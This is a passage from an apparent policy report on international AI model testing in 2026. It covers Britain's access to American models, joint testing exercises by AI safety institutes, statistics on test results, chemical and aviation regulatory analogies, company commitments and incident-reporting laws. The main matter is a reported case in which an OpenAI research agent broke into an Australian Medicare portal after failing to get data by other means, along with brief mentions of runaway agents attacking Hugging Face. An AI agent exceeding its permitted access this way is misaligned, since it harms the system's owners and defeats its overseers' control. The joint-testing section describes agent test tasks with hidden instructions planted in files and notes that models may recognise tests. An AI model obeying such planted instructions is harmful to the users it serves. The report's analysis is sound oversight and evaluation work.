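Anthropic and the administration had also fallen out earlier in the year over military uses of Anthropic's models, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. An outsider can't easily tell how much the directive was about security and how much about that dispute. The reason hardly matters for Britain, because it would have lost access either way.

### Fragile access or a quick repair

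On one reading, 2026 showed that access under a two-country agreement is fragile. Britain had what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body and a memorandum with the American institute, but it still did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg also reported, according to Business Standard, that Anthropic gave no explanation. American offices outside the institute made the decisions in June and September, and the memorandum did not restrain them. In August, the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models.

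Narayan seemed to accept part of this. Asked how durable the arrangement was, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit. He also said a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland helped secure the breakthrough. Few governments could arrange such an event, and a dependable agreement would not require one.

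The other reading is that a close partner regained access within weeks, when a large forum could not have restored it. Narayan knew whom to lobby, and the two governments did not have to agree on a text with twenty others. The EU, by comparison, had needed weeks of negotiation just to be offered Mythos. If every agreement depends on Washington's goodwill, one that officials can repair quickly may be better.

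But it isn't certain that the relationship restored access. The Business Times describes the reversal as part of a softer American stance on AI safety abroad, and Trump's new AI task force had told developers two days earlier that they must report security incidents. The request was also meant to last only until the US had done its own review. The June controls ended for everyone at once, after a deal between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, so that episode is not evidence that being a close partner helps. No large forum tried to restore access in September, so comparing the relationship with such a forum is partly hypothetical.

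The evidence somewhat favours the first reading. Both interruptions clearly exposed Britain's dependence, while the evidence that it influenced the recovery comes mainly from a minister's account of his own success. Britain was still in a better position than any other country outside the US for most of the year. A government that relies on access, however valuable, would be wise to prepare for losing it.

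Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest UK AISI should do so by putting more effort into work that needs no early access, such as building up British testing firms and researching ways to verify what AI systems do. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, in a paper the University of Surrey announced, recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other.

A published guarantee would help to settle the disagreement. It would have to state which models it covers, how long before release the partner receives them, whether the safeguards are off, and how much notice the US must give before it withdraws access. If Washington signed such a text and kept to it during a dispute, Britain's access would look much less like a favour. At present a foreign government can't tell what priority it has for access, because the White House has not published its review framework.

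A record of access for each release would be easier to produce and perhaps more informative. Narayan told Parliament in January that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Yet officials later volunteered that UK AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. The public therefore hears when the institute gets access, but learns of refusals mainly from journalists. The government had said by October 2025 that the institute had tested over 30 models, but that figure means little without knowing how many others it asked for and didn't get.

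Developers could supply part of the record. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on independent external testing, and a company could use such a section to list which institutes had access to the model and from what date. The case for close partnerships would be much stronger if these lists showed Britain receiving models weeks before launch while other allies waited, even when the US government was worried about a release. If Britain got access only when the US had no objection to anyone having the model, the partnership would be adding little.

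## Whether one country's test results can serve another

A government that can't get a model before its release might still rely on the results of a government that can. It first needs a shared vocabulary and report format, so that an official in Nairobi can tell what a team in London measured. It also needs comparable methods, so that two teams testing the same model get about the same result. The most demanding step is mutual recognition, an agreement to accept another country's test result or certificate without repeating the test. All three are part of interoperability, the degree to which one country can use tests, standards and reports made under another's rules.

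No government has yet promised to accept another's tests of a frontier model. The institutes in the Network have mostly worked on making their testing methods comparable, through three joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. The models tested are now old and their scores outdated, but the reasons testers disagreed still matter.

### Three joint testing exercises

In the first exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B. Sharing code resolved the disagreement between their results on school mathematics, but a gap between their reading comprehension scores was harder to remove. The reading test included some questions with no answer in the text, to see whether the model would invent one. On a scale of 0 to 100, the US team recorded 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and Britain 73.3. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes explains that the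 Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two used basic ones.

The American score measured what the model could do with careful prompting, and the British score measured what it did with very little. Nobody had made a mistake, but a government that received only one of the scores could easily misread it.

The second exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore and Japan led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The prompts asked for help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its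 instructions. Singapore ran the tests, a third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades. On average, these reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and answers in English were usually rated slightly better than those in other languages.

The machine grader was the main source of disagreement. It differed from the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Typically, a model gave a warning followed by harmful content, and the machine grader passed the answer because of the warning. Japan's human graders found 111 of 800 answers about crime, privacy and intellectual property unacceptable, and the machine had passed 59 of those.

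Human graders also disagreed with each other. The English and French graders read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to act on. Canada's team judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, which made some of the prompts useless as tests of misuse. Over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, so human judgement was the smaller problem. But a government with different laws would have to regrade some answers before it could use the result.

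It is also unclear exactly which models the institutes tested. Vij and colleagues say that Mistral Large and Gemma 2 each have 20 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That fits Gemma 2, but the open-weight versions of Mistral Large have 123 billion. Anyone repeating the tests would need the exact versions.

Britain led a second part of the exercise, on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on the public Cybench challenges and on a French test, with ten attempts at each item. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on prompts and software beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this sped up the review and saved them from reconciling their interpretations later.

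The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. It had the same participants as the language tests, so the US was again absent, although the testers used an American version of Cybench. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as retrieving someone else's chat history. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. One model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the other in about 23%. Two machine graders disagreed with the human graders in roughly a quarter of cases, more often than in the earlier tests of simple conversation.

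The Farsi results show why a good score can mislead. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's team suspected that the models were worse at following Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A foreign government that saw only the score might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models, labelled E and F, on 119 tasks, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also notes. They began with a common set-up, then each changed different settings. Most changes had little effect. Doubling the models' token budget, for example, produced almost no extra successes. This is encouraging for comparing results between countries, but the tests covered only two models, both fairly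 weak.

Faults in the test environment were more worrying. A keyword search found signs of these faults, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task the instructions named the wrong file, and four of ten attempts failed as a result. An institute that had corrected such faults would probably have recorded higher scores for the same models.

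Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect of temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random when raised. In their statistical analysis, higher temperature hurt Model E's performance but not Model F's. Their key findings state the opposite, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats this version. The detailed results support the analysis, because Model E's average score on one set of tasks fell by about 39% as the temperature rose. Someone probably swapped the labels. A tester who relied on the key findings would adjust the wrong model, and outsiders can't check by rerunning the tests because the models are anonymous.

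### A worked example: three successes and six

Suppose two institutes each give the same model the same hacking task ten times. One records 3 successes and the other 6. A minister who saw both reports might think the second institute had found the model twice as dangerous.

With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. In the standard exact method, the lower end for the first institute is the success rate at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 3 or more times. The upper end is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 3 or fewer times.

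| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | about 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | about 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | about 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | about 50% to 70% |

The two institutes' results, three and six successes in ten runs each, are compatible. Any true success rate between 26% and 65% fits both. Overlapping intervals are only a rough check, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If chance alone divided the nine successes between the institutes, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

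If each institute instead made a hundred runs, and the first recorded 30 successes and the second 60, chance would no longer be a plausible explanation, but a difference in elicitation might be. Suppose the first institute stops each attempt after 100 messages and the second after 300. If the model solves the task within 100 messages in 30% of attempts, and needs between 100 and 300 messages in another 30%, both institutes have measured correctly and further runs would only confirm the gap.

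The scoring rule can also hide a large difference between two institutes' results. If both report how often the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts, the first rate becomes about 97% and the second almost 100%. A government that received only these figures would not see how far apart the single-attempt success rates are.

The ten-run case is realistic. In the third exercise, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 tasks on the easier test, so a single run of those tasks would have been little evidence of what the model can do. More runs are often affordable. At the median cost of UK AISI's Zero Energy runs, a hundred runs would cost roughly $17,000 or $43,000, depending on the model. Differences in elicitation are harder to resolve, because the institutes must first agree whether to measure the most a model can do or what it usually does.

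### What the Network has agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight points on which its members agree. These include that testers should decide what they are testing for before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and estimate the uncertainty in their results. Testers should also check transcripts for faults, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

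The AI Security Institute also lists five open questions: whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, what testers should do first when money and time are short, which findings they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems rather than just the model. The members thus favour templates but haven't agreed on how uniform to make them, so the shared report format is unfinished.

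In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have software grade the answers. It recommends that they define the ability they want to measure, then choose a test that measures it and isn't so easy that the best models all score near the top.

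The advice on elicitation is the most specific. Evaluators should divide the test questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for improving their prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score only. Otherwise they could adjust the prompts to suit the questions used for scoring, and the score would overstate the model's ability.

Splitting a test this way works well when it has thousands of questions. Cybench has 40 challenges, so the final set would contain only 8 to 12, and the result could be about as uncertain as in the example above. A single task such as Zero Energy can't be split this way. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

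Evaluators should also run each question several times and keep full logs. They should record the model's exact version, the company hosting it, all settings and whether safeguards were on. They should compare a sample of machine grades with human ones, as the 2025 Japanese results suggest, and look for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test.

The Network wants testers to score answers the same way every time, but lets them vary prompts and settings when they are trying to find a model's best performance. This flexibility is sensible, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. It also means that two institutes could both follow the guidance and still end up with a gap like the one in reading comprehension in 2024.

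The guidance also excludes most of the tests that governments care about most. It does not cover attacks on safeguards, a model's tendency to behave badly, or studies of whether a model helps a novice. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents and leaves out how to interpret results. The Network has therefore agreed on methods mainly for question-and-answer tests, while the alarming results of 2026 came from agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members will pay particular attention to agents next.

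Some members published their own answers to the open questions in July. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and methods, while withholding dangerous data and details of successful attacks on safeguards. France's institute recommended first deciding which decision a test should inform, then starting with tests that need few resources to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Neither approach would solve the problem of secret tests, which another country can't repeat without the questions.

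### CAISI's draft, the EU Code and ISO/IEC standards

The Network based its guidance largely on CAISI's draft NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated tests with fixed questions. It took three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and the cost should be reasonable. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the February consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts and that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. Other members may dislike that, but American testers are more likely to use shared methods that started from an American draft.

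The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has more legal weight than CAISI's draft because developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories' evaluations must be internally valid (free of faults that distort the result), externally valid (informative about conditions outside the test) and reproducible. Signatories report the results to the AI Office. The Code sets out the quality of evidence a regulator expects from developers, while CAISI's draft covers how to run a benchmark. A British test could be part of that evidence, but the AI Office has made no general promise to accept one.

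The standards bodies ISO and IEC publish joint standards on AI, but most of these do not set out how to test a model's capabilities. ISO/IEC 22989 defines common terms. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify that a company meets them, but the certificate does not cover how well a particular model can hack. In other fields, testing laboratories seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, and accreditation bodies in many countries recognise each other's decisions. AI testers could use that system too, but only after someone had written test methods precise enough for an assessor to check.

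| Arrangement | Shared reports | Comparable methods | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-US partnership | Joint reports | Partly; shared software but mostly different tests | No |
| The Network | Agreed principles, no fixed template | Partly, for automated tests | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, from developers to the AI Office | General quality requirements | No |
| Paris Call | Standard format promised | Common framework promised | No |
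| ISO/IEC standards | Common terms | Little on frontier models | Not for model tests |

### How regulators came to trust each other's chemical tests

Countries have solved a similar problem for chemicals. Since 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. When a laboratory in one member country tests a pesticide by an agreed OECD method and under the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, regulators in the other members have to accept the data. Manufacturers don't have to repeat studies in each country, which spares laboratory animals and, by the OECD's estimate, saves more than €300 million a year.

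Good Laboratory Practice sets rules for how a laboratory plans a study, keeps its records and stores its samples, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened. The need for such rules was clear in the 1970s, when US investigators found fabricated results at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories. Regulators had relied on its studies for years.

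Each government inspects its own laboratories and audits their studies. Inspectors from other countries then evaluate whether those inspections are good enough, so nobody has to rely on a government's word alone. Countries outside the OECD, including India, South Africa and Singapore, have joined the system after passing such an evaluation.

The duty to accept another country's test results covers only the data. Two regulators can use the same rat study and reach opposite decisions about a pesticide because they tolerate different risks. This limit probably made the system easier to join, since no country had to give up control of its own market.

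### What the Boeing 737 MAX did to trust between regulators

Aviation regulators go further and rely on each other's judgements as well as data. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept much of each other's work on aircraft designed in the other's territory. The accepting agency still validates the design, but it concentrates on selected issues instead of starting again. EASA accepted the Boeing 737 MAX this way in 2017.

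Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor reading caused an automated flight-control system, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood how the system had changed during development. EASA had relied on the FAA's certification, so it also depended on the work the FAA had delegated to Boeing.

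EASA reviewed the design of the repaired 737 MAX itself instead of relying only on the FAA. It examined other flight controls as well as MCAS, and made its own test flights. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, with slightly different conditions. For instance, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The agreement remained in force, but EASA examined American designs more closely afterwards.

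### Which of these conditions AI testing meets

Chemical regulators started with agreed test methods, but AI testers have these only for simpler tests. Developers and outside evaluators told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that the science is far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as intended. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that each step from a single model to a system of several agents introduces more variation.

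Unlike two laboratories testing samples of the same chemical, two institutes may not be testing quite the same model, even when the name is identical, because hosting companies can run it with different settings that change its abilities. Careful records of the version and host would reduce this problem. A model that behaves differently because it detects a test is harder to deal with, since there may be no sign that it has detected one.

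No foreign inspectors visit AI safety institutes. The third exercise suggests such visits would be worthwhile, because an inspector with access to the logs could have found the broken environments and the swapped labels. Rules for evaluators' independence are also at an early stage. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to have no significant other business with frontier developers, keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These would be reasonable conditions for recognising a private tester's results abroad, but so far they exist only in the letter.

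The most important missing condition for accepting another country's results is probably the ability to check again when trust breaks down. EASA could keep the 737 MAX from flying in Europe until Boeing satisfied the agency. UK AISI has no such power over an American developer, and most other institutes have never had access to an unreleased model. Accepting another country's results would help these institutes most, but they are also the least able to notice a poor first test.

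Avoiding repeat tests is a weaker reason to accept another country's results for AI models than for chemicals. A toxicity study can take years, while an institute that already has a test and access to the model can often repeat a run for a few hundred dollars. A government with access therefore has little reason to accept someone else's result unchecked. A government without access most needs the complete record of the test.

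The language exercises already worked partly this way. Singapore ran the models, and teams elsewhere read the transcripts and graded the answers. With full logs, Kenya could judge answers in Kiswahili, apply its own laws and spot a task that failed because of a missing file, without access to the model. It still couldn't find out what the model would have done with better prompts or more time.

The chemical system therefore seems a better guide than the aviation one. Governments could begin by accepting each other's data and logs from agreed tests on released models, while each decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Unreleased models would have to come later, because the logs might reveal a developer's secrets or instructions for an attack, and the developer's contract may forbid the institute that tested the model from sharing them.

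## What makes companies and governments keep their word

A government that accepts another country's test data relies on the developer's promise to submit the model it intends to release and the foreign institute's promise to pass on what it finds. Few such promises are legally binding, and even binding ones are hard to enforce from abroad. Some parties keep them anyway because they fear a regulator at home or want the cooperation to continue.

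### The foreign-investment test

The White House Accord does badly on the legal test for US foreign-investment agreements, partly because, as Homeland Security News Wire points out, it leaves the companies' commercial incentives unchanged.

The same four criteria apply to other promises about testing. Roughly, a promise is effective if keeping it would reduce the risk, and verifiable if someone can find out whether the party kept it. It is monitorable if someone has the job of checking over time, and enforceable if someone can impose consequences for breaking it.

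| Promise | Effective | Verifiable | Monitorable | Enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral memorandum (UK-US, 2024) | Partly; joint tests took place | Partly; test reports are public, access terms are not | Yes, by the partner | No |
| Summit declaration (Bletchley, 2023) | Little; names no specific test | Hardly | No body has the task | No |
| Company commitment (White House, 2023) | Partly | Only from what companies publish | No mechanism | No penalty of its own |
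| Domestic statute (EU AI Act, 2024) | Probably, within the EU market | Yes, through documents and evaluations | Yes, by the AI Office | Yes, by fines and recalls |

The memorandum secures compliance better than its legal form suggests, because the two institutes work together each week and each can see whether the other is doing its share. The statute secures compliance best, but the European Commission has held the powers listed in the statute's row only since August 2026.

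### How companies scored on their commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores how well all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024, kept their promises to the Biden White House. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), the three indicators were whether the company did it internally, whether it used outsiders, and whether it covered all the risks named in the commitment. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

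The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%.

On testing, every company reported its model's capabilities, which also helps to advertise the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming on all the listed risks. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with the government, which they earned through their separate agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The other 14 had made the same general promise but published nothing that met the standard. A specific agreement with a named institute therefore seems to produce more than a broad promise to the president, although the two companies that signed one may have been the most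 willing to begin with.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results; the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies.

These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company may guard its weights well and have good reason not to explain how, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some scoring was also generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. The evidence ends in December 2024, and the researchers could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments.

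Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The study assessed what the companies wrote, not whether they followed it. The criteria were also stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company kept about a third of its promises.

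Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has complied. Each company could then publish a report six months later on what it had done. This would take little effort, and it would help more with verifying compliance than with enforcing it.

### What the European Union can do since August 2026

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations until a year later. Its AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600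 million.

The strongest power is the European Commission's power over the market, and UK AISI and CAISI have nothing comparable. Asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The AI Office began by sending two sets of information requests in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one, it asked developers of advanced models about security, independent outside evaluation and how they monitor a model after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ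 العملي* (2026).

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday. According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". A developer still has reason to answer carefully, because the Commission can fine it for incorrect or misleading information and can evaluate the model itself if the answer is inadequate.

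The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act mainly covers models that companies place on the EU market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal research model. If the sceptics are right, the strictest AI law in force doesn't clearly cover the kind of accident that alarmed governments most in 2026.

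There are practical limits too. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have a transition period, as Arab48 notes. The AI Office also needs a safe place to run models before it can evaluate them itself. In September the Commission was still building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until these are ready, the Office will depend heavily on what developers and outside evaluators report.

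### American duties to report

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department began requiring developers of some powerful models to report their safety test results before release, a federal duty that lasted about a year. The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of the economy, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024). The department would not say which companies had to comply. Because the duty rested on an executive order, President Trump could end it on his own.

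State laws are harder to undo. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require an audit. New York's similar law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Both states can seek financial penalties. Neither state has a duty to share incident reports with foreign governments, such as those of Australia or Kenya.

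In October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force declared that reporting and fixing security incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that nobody specified how the government would monitor compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report. A week later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, described mandatory reporting as still under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from 4 October to make recommendations. For now its statement is closer to a strongly worded request than to a law, although companies that depend on the government's goodwill may well comply.

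### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The accident crossed a border, and no law required OpenAI to report it. OpenAI had assigned the internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from an Australian health agency. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records.

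Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. These dates are in Australian time, which is why other accounts put the intrusion on 18 June.

| Date | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the intrusion during a review of past runs | OpenAI's security team |
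| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox of Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Nobody new; the email goes unnoticed |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | Services Australia's security team |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate | The national cyber agency |
| About 19 September | Word reaches the top of government | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
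| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |

Nobody seems to have noticed the intrusion for about 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. OpenAI's explanation, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), is that it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. It has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and did not mention the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told parliament that Altman had not known about it.

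The Australian government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from a public inbox to its AI Safety Institute, the body best placed to understand it. A legal duty to notify would not have shortened that delay unless it also specified whom to notify.

OpenAI and Anthropic had no duty to tell the authorities. Both acknowledged in parliament that the decision had been theirs, and said they would welcome a law, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard as it went along. Australia belonged to the Network and had signed an agreement with UK AISI the month before the intrusion, but these arrangements cover testing methods and research, and neither is known to require anyone to report an accident.

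The legality of the intrusion itself remains untested. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the Australian Federal Police said only that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

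On 10 November the government announced a safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Officials will also consider a new offence of failing to prevent a model from causing harm. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 and has not yet set a reporting deadline.

A three-day reporting deadline, for example, would have removed most of the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach and said nothing, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without his company's email. A reporting law therefore depends on developers searching their own records, and a careless developer would have less to report than a diligent one. Australia's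 plan to protect companies that report promptly from some penalties should help a little, but a duty to monitor agents while they run would probably help more.

### How a national law can support an international promise

At the Seoul summit in 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral promised to assess their models' risks. The EU's AI Act now requires much the same of companies offering the most advanced models in Europe, and all five have signed the EU's code of practice for complying with it. A company that skips the assessment now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. The Act doesn't refer to the Seoul promises, but they probably made its requirement easier to accept, because the companies could hardly call it unreasonable after promising to do much the same thing.

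Australia may go further and use an international body directly. A parliamentary committee recommended in late November that evaluators with employee-like access assess frontier developers. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that developers training models abroad could meet the same requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. A test in London or Washington might then satisfy an Australian law, which would give the institutes' joint work a legal weight it has never had. This is still only a recommendation, and it would work only if the foreign institute gets the model and may share its findings.

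National law can influence a foreign company when the company wants something in that country. OpenAI and Anthropic have customers in Australia, and each has agreed to buy computing power from data centres there that are still awaiting clearance. This gives the Australian government more influence over them than its criminal law does. A small country with few customers and no data centres has much less influence. A developer can also respond to a strict law by not offering a model in that country, though people there can still download the model if it is open-weight.

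A foreign law also can't override the developer's home government. If Australia required OpenAI to let outsiders test a model, and the US government forbade OpenAI to share that model abroad, as it did with Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI could obey both only by keeping the model out of Australia. The Australian regulator could fine OpenAI but not the US Commerce Department, so governments need other reasons to keep their promises to each other.

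### How an agreement can hold without a court

No court can settle a dispute over the UK-US memorandum, but the two institutes have kept working together. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, offers a partial explanation.

Suppose two institutes decide every few months whether to share their findings. If both share, each gets a payoff R, the reward. An institute that takes its partner's findings and withholds its own gets T, the temptation. If neither shares, each gets P, the punishment. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P, so if the institutes dealt with each other only once, each would be tempted to withhold its findings.

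If the institutes expect to meet again, future rounds also affect their choices. Let d be the weight an institute gives to the next round compared with this one. At d = 0.9, it values a benefit in the next round at 90% of the same benefit now. Suppose also that if one institute holds back once, its partner never shares with it again.

Sharing forever is then worth R/(1 − d). Holding back brings T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Sharing is at least as good when

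d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what an institute gains by cheating once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls in the next round, when the punishment begins. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9, sharing is worth 30 and cheating 14, so the agreement holds without a court to enforce it.

A partner may also drop the deal for reasons of its own, such as an election. If there is a 30% chance of this after each round, and both sides get P from then on, the effective weight on future cooperation falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is still above 0.5. Once the chance exceeds about 44%, the weight falls below 0.5 and each institute does better by holding back now. At 50%, for example, the weight is 0.45. An unpredictable government can therefore weaken an agreement before breaking any promise, because its partner has less future cooperation to lose.

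Cooperation is also hardest to sustain for the models that partners most want to test, because the temptation to keep them secret, T, can be higher. If a new model is exceptionally good at hacking, for example, T might rise to 10. The threshold would then be 7/9, or about 0.78, and a 30% chance that the partner drops out would be enough to end the sharing.

These numbers are invented, and the model simplifies a good deal. It assumes that each side can see whether the other has held back, but British testers can't easily tell when the Americans have withheld a finding. It also assumes the same payoffs for both sides, although Britain needs access to American AI systems more than the US needs British testers. And it leaves out the developer, which owns the AI system and can refuse both governments access.

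Punishing a partner forever is unrealistic too. Britain did not end its cooperation when it lost early access to new models in September, and a partner that never forgave would also punish honest mistakes. The formula shows that cooperation can last once it has begun, but not that it will begin. If two institutes have never shared anything, neither has a reason to start alone. Withdrawing cooperation after a breach is also too late if the breach has already let a catastrophe happen.

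### What outsiders could check

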